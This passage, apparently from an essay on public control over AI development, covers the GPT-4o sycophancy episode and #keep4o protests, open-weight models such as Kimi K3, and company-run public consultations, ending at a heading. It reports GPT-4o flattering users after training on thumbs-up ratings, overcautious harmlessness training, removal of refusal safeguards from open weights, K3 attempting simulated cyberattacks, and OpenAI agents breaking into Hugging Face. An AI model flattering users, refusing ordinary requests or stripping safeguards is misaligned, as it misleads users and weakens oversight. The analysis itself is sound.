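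*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the first few days. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews rose nearly ninefold. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March it beat ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time, and its in-app subscription revenue had risen by about a quarter two days in a row. This is more or less what Mises would have predicted, since many people liked the position a company took and gave it their money.

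OpenAI lost far fewer users than Claude's success might suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but the total was only 2% below the previous week's, so part of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, so they don't show how many people returned to ChatGPT.

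It is also unclear how much money was at stake. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) put the Pentagon contract at $200 million, about what 830,000 subscribers pay in a year at $20 a month. QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, that total included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website.

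Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports that by the Monday night Altman had admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised additions to the contract. These would rule out the domestic surveillance of Americans and keep intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services. The timing suggests that the backlash helped, though bad publicity might have had the same effect without any cancellations. The boycott probably altered one decision about who may use the model and for what. It did not stop the deal, and the new terms will last for as long as OpenAI and the Pentagon want them to. The terms also offered no protection to subscribers in France worried about American surveillance of the French.

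### Complaining about GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. Users have had more occasions to complain about it than about any other AI model, and the first arose because OpenAI tried to listen to them.

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In one stage of training, a model writes several answers to a request, and the training program scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version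 praised people too much, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI gave their opinion more weight. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to withdraw it on 28 April, after users complained and its own monitoring showed a problem.

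A person who gives a thumbs-up to praise of her business plan is judging one answer. She does not necessarily want a chatbot that praises every plan, though Mises might say that the users got what they voted for. Like Pettit's arm-waver, the users had a large influence on GPT-4o's character but no control over it. They had set no goal for its character, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats setting goals as part of being in control. OpenAI decided to count their ratings and how much weight to give them.

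Their complaints afterwards were more like control, since they wanted the flattery to stop and got the update withdrawn within days. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before future launches and to hold back models that failed. Those promises concern production decisions that matter more than a single update, but they were the company's own commitments and it could drop them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the affair, also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality and said the company was exploring "democratic feedback", a kind of consultation that it would run itself.

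The next protest began after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for instance in creative work. Others objected mainly to having no choice. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one user wrote. Galbraith's argument has some force here, because nobody could have wanted GPT-4o's particular warmth before OpenAI produced it, but the users' distress at losing it was real.

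Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman announced its return for paying users first. But in late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o for such conversations might therefore get a different model even after selecting it.

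On 29 January 2026 the company gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. This protest was bigger than the last but achieved less, as the company went ahead with the retirement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, from 6,270 accounts in the eight months to March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement in February. Few protesters seem to have considered leaving a good option. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was as good.

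OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had taken over its best features. The percentage understates demand a little, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users and most people use ChatGPT free. But the protesters could probably have hurt the company much less by leaving in February than in August, when the model had only just stopped being everyone's default. If so, their influence depended on more than OpenAI's goodwill. It also came from the threat that they would leave, which had weakened by February.

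The retirement of GPT-4o cannot be called a defeat for the public, because 6,270 accounts do not represent hundreds of millions of users, let alone everyone else. OpenAI considered less emotional reliance on the chatbot one of GPT-5's improvements, and a man whose lonely brother talked to GPT-4o all night might have been glad to see it retired. Protests don't reflect the views of people like him unless they protest too.

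The August campaign won the model about six more months in ChatGPT. It may have had a longer effect on the model's successors, because OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and more settings for tone. These are changes to what the company trained its models to do. But there is no sign that the protests affected how large the next model was, whose writing it learned from, how much computing power OpenAI bought or how fast the company moved. Few of the protesters had asked about such things.

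Mises's example of the bakers helps explain why the remaining admirers of GPT-4o could not switch to another supplier. If one baker stops making rye bread, another can start, because the recipe is no secret. Only OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights. It kept offering some versions through its API, but, as Wu notes, four days after the retirement it removed the one that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024. People who wanted the later GPT-4o could not run it themselves or pay another company to run it.

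## What users gain when they can download and modify a model

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the model's admirers could have kept it running after February 2026 and altered it to suit themselves. Users who alter a product do some of the work of producing it, so permission to modify might bring them closer to production than buying or complaining does. Programmers have argued this about ordinary software since the 1980s.

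### Users who make their own improvements

Around 1980, the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a Xerox laser printer that kept jamming. Richard Stallman, a programmer there, had altered the software of an earlier printer so that it alerted people whose documents were stuck. He could not make the same change to the new one because Xerox had not supplied the source code, the text that programmers read and edit. He asked a researcher at another university for a copy, but the researcher had promised to keep the code secret.

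Stallman started the free software movement in 1983. It calls a program free if users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. A seller may still charge for it. Stallman was mainly concerned with control. He argued that if users can't change a program, whoever can change it has power over them. Even people who can't write code benefit, since they can install a neighbour's improved version or pay somebody to write one.

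Free software also lets dissatisfied users copy the code and develop it themselves, which programmers call forking. In 2010, volunteers who distrusted Oracle, the new owner of the office software OpenOffice, forked it to create LibreOffice. Oracle stopped developing OpenOffice the following year. The volunteers could make the next version because they had the source code and needed only ordinary computers.

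The economist Eric von Hippel found that many users modify the products they use. His *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) describes how cyclists in California built the first mountain bikes in the 1970s from old frames, balloon tyres and motorcycle brakes, years before a large manufacturer sold one. It also reports a survey of 131 people who ran websites on Apache, a free web-server program. The 19% who had changed or added to its security features were more satisfied with Apache than the rest. But most respondents had made no such changes, even though the survey covered technically skilled users.

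Von Hippel used "democratising innovation" to mean that users are "increasingly able to innovate for themselves". Users have done this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, describes one example. Moonshot published code that speeds up the model's processing of prompts, and Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, made that code faster on one kind of chip. The vLLM team tested his changes, refined them and adopted them within a day. Mishra influenced how fast people everywhere can run K3, but only after Moonshot had decided what the model would be.

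### What an open-weight release hands over

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model to draft letters to patients can run it on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building and nobody can close the hospital's account. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a provider might change a hosted model soon after the hospital has tested it.

The hospital can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own examples, such as 5,000 good letters in Welsh. One common method keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers that adjust their effect. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, though the hospital still needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

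Inspecting a model is harder than reading source code, because the weights are billions of numbers with no comments to explain them. But researchers can measure a model's internal activity as it answers, and sometimes change it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. In each they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether the model refused a harmful request. When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. Someone who has the weights can therefore study a model's safeguards in a way that users of a hosted model can't, and can also remove them.

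The hospital has gained a lot of control over its own copy, but much less over production.

| Decision | With a hosted model | With a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | The user can give it instructions, within the owner's limits | The user can retrain it |
| Which requests it refuses | The owner decides | The user decides for her copy |
| When to alter or withdraw it | The owner decides | The user decides for her copy |
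| What data it learned from | The owner decided | Moonshot decided |
| How large the next model is, and how soon it comes | The owner decides | Moonshot decides |
| Whether to publish the next model's weights | The owner decides | Moonshot decides |

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West think that talk of openness hides the decisions in the lower half of this table. Their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, grants that openness can let people examine, reuse and extend a model, but denies that it makes the AI industry less concentrated. Building a large model takes computing power, data, specialised software, and the labour of people who label data and rate answers, and a few companies dominate much of this. Even a non-profit that publishes everything, including its data and code, still needs a supplier for its chips.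 The researchers add that companies gain from releasing models and tools because outsiders then make improvements that fit the companies' own systems.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that open weights spread the power to define acceptable behaviour for a model. When one company hosts a model for hundreds of millions of people, it decides for all of them how the model should discuss sex, religion or suicide. If the weights are public, a women's refuge and a Catholic school can each train a version that suits them. This is a real transfer of power, but it doesn't change who controls the inputs that Widder and colleagues list.

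The other reply is that Kimi K3 came from a company outside the American giants, which would be surprising if those giants controlled production. This does suggest that Widder and colleagues overstated how closed the field is to newcomers. But Kimi K3's users still have no vote in the company's production decisions.

The dispute is partly about the word "open". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so releasing only the weights does not qualify. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes the model's structure in detail but does not identify its training data.

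### Who can run Kimi K3

According to its model card, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and stores each in 4 bits. The weights therefore need about 1.4 terabytes of memory.

- 2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes
- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = 9.9, so at least ten chips

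Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, while a very good gaming card has about 32. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one fragment of text, but which ones it uses varies between fragments, so a machine needs quick access to all the parameters.

Ten chips is slightly too few. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, which would take twelve. The download is that large partly because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 numbers and some of the weights use 16 bits. The chips also need working memory for the text the model processes and generates. Since H200s usually come in servers of eight, SGLang's *Kimi K3* deployment guide uses two servers, or 16 chips. The model "can barely fit" in one server of eight B300s, a larger Nvidia chip, according to vLLM. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post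 announcing the model, recommends 64 chips or more for efficiency.

Servers like these cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so the buyers will be governments, large companies and some universities and hospitals. Renting makes K3 available to many more people. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older chips for $64 an hour and had it ready eleven minutes after starting the software. A research group could spend an afternoon probing the model for about $250, but running it all year would cost about $561,000.

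For most people, K3 would be much cheaper to use through Moonshot's API, which charges $3 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) sent and $15 per million received. A 1,000-token question with an answer of the same length costs 1.8 cents, so the $64 needed to rent the chips for an hour would buy about 3,500 of these exchanges. People who use the API have only hosted access, but they are still better off than GPT-4o's admirers were, because another company may be able to offer K3 if Moonshot withdraws it.

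Moonshot AI has some say over which companies can offer K3 to customers. Its licence lets anyone run, modify and sell the model. But a business that gives customers direct access to K3 must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Stallman's movement would not call K3 free software, because the movement requires that users be free to run and redistribute a program for any purpose. The terms are also stricter than those for K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out, K2's licence required only that very large products display the model's name.

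People who can't rent 32 chips can download a smaller model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A household can therefore have its own copy of a model if it accepts one that is up to a year behind the best.

### How far open models trail closed ones

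Moonshot says that K3 trails the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Measurements of the general gap between open and closed models in 2026 range from about four to eight months.

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from an index that combines many tests. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives longer lags for particular skills, with about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture and six to seven months for attacking and defending computer systems.

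In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. But Epoch's general estimate of the gap rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so it isn't clear that the gap is closing.

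All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers can prepare their models for a test they can see. The essay adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

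Anyone who modifies an open model is working with roughly what the leading developers had six months earlier. A hospital that uses the model to draft letters will hardly notice the lag, but it matters more for control over production, because the leading developers are meanwhile deciding what the next frontier model will be.

The developer also chooses which models to open. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later, it released GPT-5 only as a hosted model. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

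### The companies' letter

On 24 July 2026, amid talk of an American ban and three days before K3's weights came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatory companies that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August and describes the letter as an attempt to discourage the American government from restricting open models.

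Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version on the company's website, argues that open weights spread the gains from AI, strengthen competition and let many researchers find and repair faults. It also promises customers "greater control", meaning that organisations can control their own data, adapt models to their needs, run them where they like and avoid dependence on a single supplier. These worthwhile freedoms all concern the use of a finished model. The letter doesn't propose giving customers or citizens a say in what developers train.

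OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX signed the letter, and Anthropic did not. Nearly all the signatories are companies, investors or technical organisations, and many would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent those chips out. The letter's arguments could still be right, but these interests are a reason to examine them without assuming that the signatories speak for the public. Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading AI companies' support for open models was genuine, which is a fair question because OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed.

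Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, objects on safety grounds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example is real, but Hugging Face is an AI company with plenty of engineers, so we can't infer much from its success about how a hospital would do.

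### A release cannot be recalled

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update of GPT-4o because the model ran on computers it controlled. Moonshot could not do that with K3. It could publish a corrected version and ask everybody to switch, but people who preferred the old one could keep it and pass it on. The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A developer therefore cannot take a released model away from a hospital that depends on it or from a criminal who misuses it.

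The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates what capabilities Moonshot has made permanently available. The two institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A real, well-defended network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove them.

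The release of an open model can affect people who never use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet delivered them to users, so each fix revealed a weakness that most users' browsers still had. Firefox users had no part in Z.ai's decision to publish the model or in Mozilla's decision to sign the letter on open weights.

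A developer that keeps its weights private also decides for other people, as GPT-4o's users discovered. But it can still publish the weights later if the public or a government persuades it to, whereas a developer that has published them cannot take them back. People who favour democratic control therefore have a reason to want the public to decide before release, even if they expect it to approve.

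Letting each developer decide whether to publish its model also favours the least cautious one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real developers read the same research and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still be higher than if a single body made the decision with the same 20% chance of error.

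### How much control a copy gives

A downloaded copy largely meets the condition that influence must not depend on goodwill, but only for the copy itself. Moonshot can't take back the hospital's weights, and the hospital can move them elsewhere if the company it rents chips from becomes difficult. But the hospital can't be sure that the next model will be open. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. People who had built their work on Llama could keep their copies, but they couldn't require Meta to open Llama's successor.

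Users who can download a model have unequal influence over it. Anyone can download K3, but only people with money and skill can modify it, just as only a minority of skilled webmasters modified Apache. Because others can benefit from their work, this inequality is milder than the one between a subscriber and a firm that spends a hundred times as much. People who are affected by a release but do not use the model gain no influence. If K3 learned from a novelist's books without her permission, she could download it and train her copy to write less like her, but everyone else's copy would stay the same.

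Open weights do worst on the condition that influence must work. LibreOffice's volunteers could threaten Oracle because they could write the next version themselves, but dissatisfied users of K3 can't easily train the next Kimi. Epoch estimates that training K2.5, a predecessor of K3, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Repeating that on Hyperstack's 32 chips would take about 14 years and cost some $8 million, if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second. To finish in three months, a group would have to rent around 1,800 chips. It would also need the training data, which Moonshot hasn't published, and money for engineers and failed experiments. This is far too expensive for volunteers, but a government could afford it, and some public bodies have already built their own models.

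## Public consultations run by AI companies

Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model, but the companies that do sometimes ask the public how a model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this since 2023. Unlike a thumbs-up button, a consultation lets people give a view on the rules as well as react to an answer. In Pettit's terms, they are at least aiming at control. Whether they get it depends on what the company does before and after it asks them.

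### From a question to a trained model

If a developer wants the public's view on how its chatbot should reply to a woman who says she has stopped taking her medication, someone has to decide five things.

1. The question. The developer could ask how the chatbot should word its reply, whether it should discuss medicines at all, or whether the company should be selling it to patients.
2. The participants. Organisers can draw names by lot or pay a survey company to find people who match the population in age and income. They also have to choose the population, which might be the chatbot's users, one country or the whole world.
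3. The way of combining views. They might count votes, or keep only those proposals that opposing groups both support.
4. The training. If people want the chatbot to be "kind but honest", engineers must turn that into rules, examples or scores, and decide how much it counts against the model's other goals.
5. The use of the result. Somebody has the power to adopt it, alter it or drop it.

### Anthropic's public constitution

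In 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grading model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Anthropic's employees had compiled the constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology, asked Americans to write another.

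*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation with 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who already had some familiarity with generative AI, because earlier participants without it had been confused. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of it.

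Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which the Collective Intelligence Project kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements that were technically infeasible or about the product's capabilities. One of the rejected statements would have denied people with a criminal record access to AI. It concerned who may use the product, which is a production decision.

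Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. To score a statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 99% support in the first group and 70% in the second would score 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.69, while one with 86% support in both would score about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The first would fail even if the first group were nine times as large as the second, although 96% of all participants would then have agreed with it. The method protects a minority from the majority, but it gives each member of the smaller group more weight. The researchers chose the cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

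About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some contentious questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

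Participants chose the principles, but engineers decided how strongly the model would follow them, without a vote. Early versions of both models were trained so heavily for harmlessness that they might respond to "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful answers. Anthropic fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data, and admitted that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected.

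The public's model was for research only. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it did release. A note on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) records that the company published a new constitution in January 2026. Anthropic had made no binding promise to the participants about what later versions would contain, and it had not asked them what data Claude should learn from, how large the next model should be or when to release it.

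### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), required each team to involve at least 500 people. It suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and let teams add their own. The grants covered only how a model behaves, partly because OpenAI could easily test changes in behaviour. The announcement also said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", which the teams could not provide. The results were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

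OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with limited access to digital technology. A team from the Philippines found that speech-recognition software worked poorly on several of the country's main languages.

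OpenAI did not report that the grants had changed any model. One Project's *How to Make AI*, which argues for citizens' assemblies on AI, says the experiments never became binding. The experiments did lead OpenAI to set up a "Collective Alignment" team to gather public input and train models on it.

By August 2025 OpenAI had used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on matters where reasonable people disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, and it did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

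To find out whether people agreed with a document they hadn't read, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Earlier training on human preferences had probably shaped the model's rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules OpenAI had written down.

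OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one method, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. This was slower, but the researcher found things the model had missed, such as the value people placed on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant.

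OpenAI had some good reasons to be cautious. Someone who ranks answers to a single political question has not considered what would happen if a campaign used the same permissive rule to manipulate voters on a large scale. But this is also a reason to give participants more time and information, as the company largely acknowledged. The survey was also narrow. It came out in the same month as the first protests over GPT-4o's removal, but it covered how a model should answer, not which models the company should keep.

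### How much power the participants had

Ovadya and colleagues have devised a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. They illustrate it with a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the company, which decides when to ask and what about | A panel makes recommendations and the company interprets them |
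| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company rejects it on grounds or by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel writes the rules and the company may amend or veto them |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules apply as written, if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a condition fixed in advance occurs | A panel meets whenever the company plans to deploy a certain kind of model |
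| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Public bodies decide when to reopen the rules, and how |

The scale is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Sherry Arnstein, an American urban policy specialist, published a similar scale in 1969, the "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks ways of involving citizens by how much power they gain.

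Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" reached level 1. OpenAI's survey also belongs at level 1, because the company chose the timing and topics and interpreted the answers itself. The grants barely qualify, if at all, because no particular decision depended on their results. OpenAI had said that the specific answers mattered less than finding better methods. No developer appears to have held a binding consultation in 2026.

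A process can be at a high level without being democratic in other respects. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's social networks, and Ovadya and colleagues place it at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are at level 1 because they only inform the company. In Pettit's terms, the forums do better than the board on equal influence but worse on effective influence.

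Participants at level 1 depend entirely on the company's goodwill. Participants at level 3 still depend on it if the company can cancel the arrangement next year, just as the café staff who set the rota depend on their manager's goodwill. They would stop depending on it only if the company could not undo the commitment by itself, for instance because it had signed an enforceable contract. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask whether an organisation is able to bind itself, legally or technically, as well as whether it has promised to. They also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because a company could end up bound to a bad decision made by badly informed people.

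### Development as a chain of choices

The Democracy Levels don't settle which decisions should go to the public, so a company could put its chatbot's manners at level 3 and keep everything else at level 0. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people have a legitimate interest in a series of decisions, from whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, through the data, its labels, the model's design, the training goals, fine-tuning and deployment, to the sources and principles the system uses while it is running. The three company exercises dealt almost entirely with fine-tuning.

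Bachmann and colleagues analyse each step with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose five groups must agree on the highest error rate to allow before a system goes on sale, and they propose 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 50%. The average is 11.4%, mostly because of the one extreme answer. The median, or middle value, is 2%, and it stays at 2% however much the last group exaggerates. That makes the median a better rule if some groups might name extreme figures to get their way.

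Choosing principles for a constitution resembles electing a committee, with the principles as candidates. Some election rules would give a group with a fifth of the voters roughly a fifth of the seats. Anthropic's method instead dropped any principle that one group strongly disliked. It excluded a statement that AI should put the common good first and another that AI should put individual liberty first. A proportional rule might have included both, and the model would then have been trained on conflicting principles. Neither approach is obviously right, but they produce different models, and participants in a consultation rarely get to choose between them.

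The paper also treats a finished AI system as a kind of voting rule, which takes in a user's request along with everyone's stated preferences and produces an answer. Researchers can then test whether public input does any good by comparing the system's answers with and without it. If everybody prefers the answer without it, something has gone wrong. The approach also shows that equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally and so passes the usual test of equality among voters.

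Bachmann and colleagues have not tried out their theory on a developer. They assume that every use of a general-purpose system would need separate approval, which would require an enormous number of votes for a chatbot used for almost everything. They also say little about how fast a company should move or who should get the profits. But their list shows how small a part of production the companies have opened to consultation.

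### Free votes on a short list

A company that lets people vote on a bigger decision can still keep most of the power by choosing the options. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. For example, a developer with a new model might ask a panel of 100 people whether to release it now, delay it for three months of further tests by its own staff, wait until independent testers approve it, or shelve it for good. In this example, the panel's preferences are as follows.

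| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Independent approval | Delay | Release now | Shelve |
| 15 | Delay | Independent approval | Release now | Shelve |
| 25 | Release now | Delay | Independent approval | Shelve |

If the panel votes on all four options, independent approval wins with 60 votes. But the developer doesn't want outsiders in the building, so it offers only "release now" and "delay". Delay wins by 75 votes to 25, a bigger majority than independent approval would have had, and the company can truthfully announce that three-quarters of the panel backed its testing plan.

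If the developer wants to release the model at once, it can offer the panel only "release now" and "shelve". All 100 members vote for release, although 75 of them would have preferred either of two other options. Nobody has lied to the panel or miscounted, and every vote has the same weight. The result could even be binding, at level 3. But independent approval can't win however the panel votes, so the process violates what social choice theory calls non-imposition, the requirement that every option should be able to win if enough people want it.

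Organisers always have to leave something out, if only because some options are impossible. Bachmann and colleagues suggest limiting a vote on a model's design to designs that can do the job, and using people's preferences mainly to rule out socially undesirable ones. But a developer can easily call an option infeasible when it is merely unwelcome. Participants in Anthropic's consultation had some protection against a short list because they could add their own statements, though moderators decided which were in scope. OpenAI's survey participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria for a good answer, but they could not add a prompt about the pace of development. To control the agenda as well, the public would need something like level 5.

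### Practice or public relations

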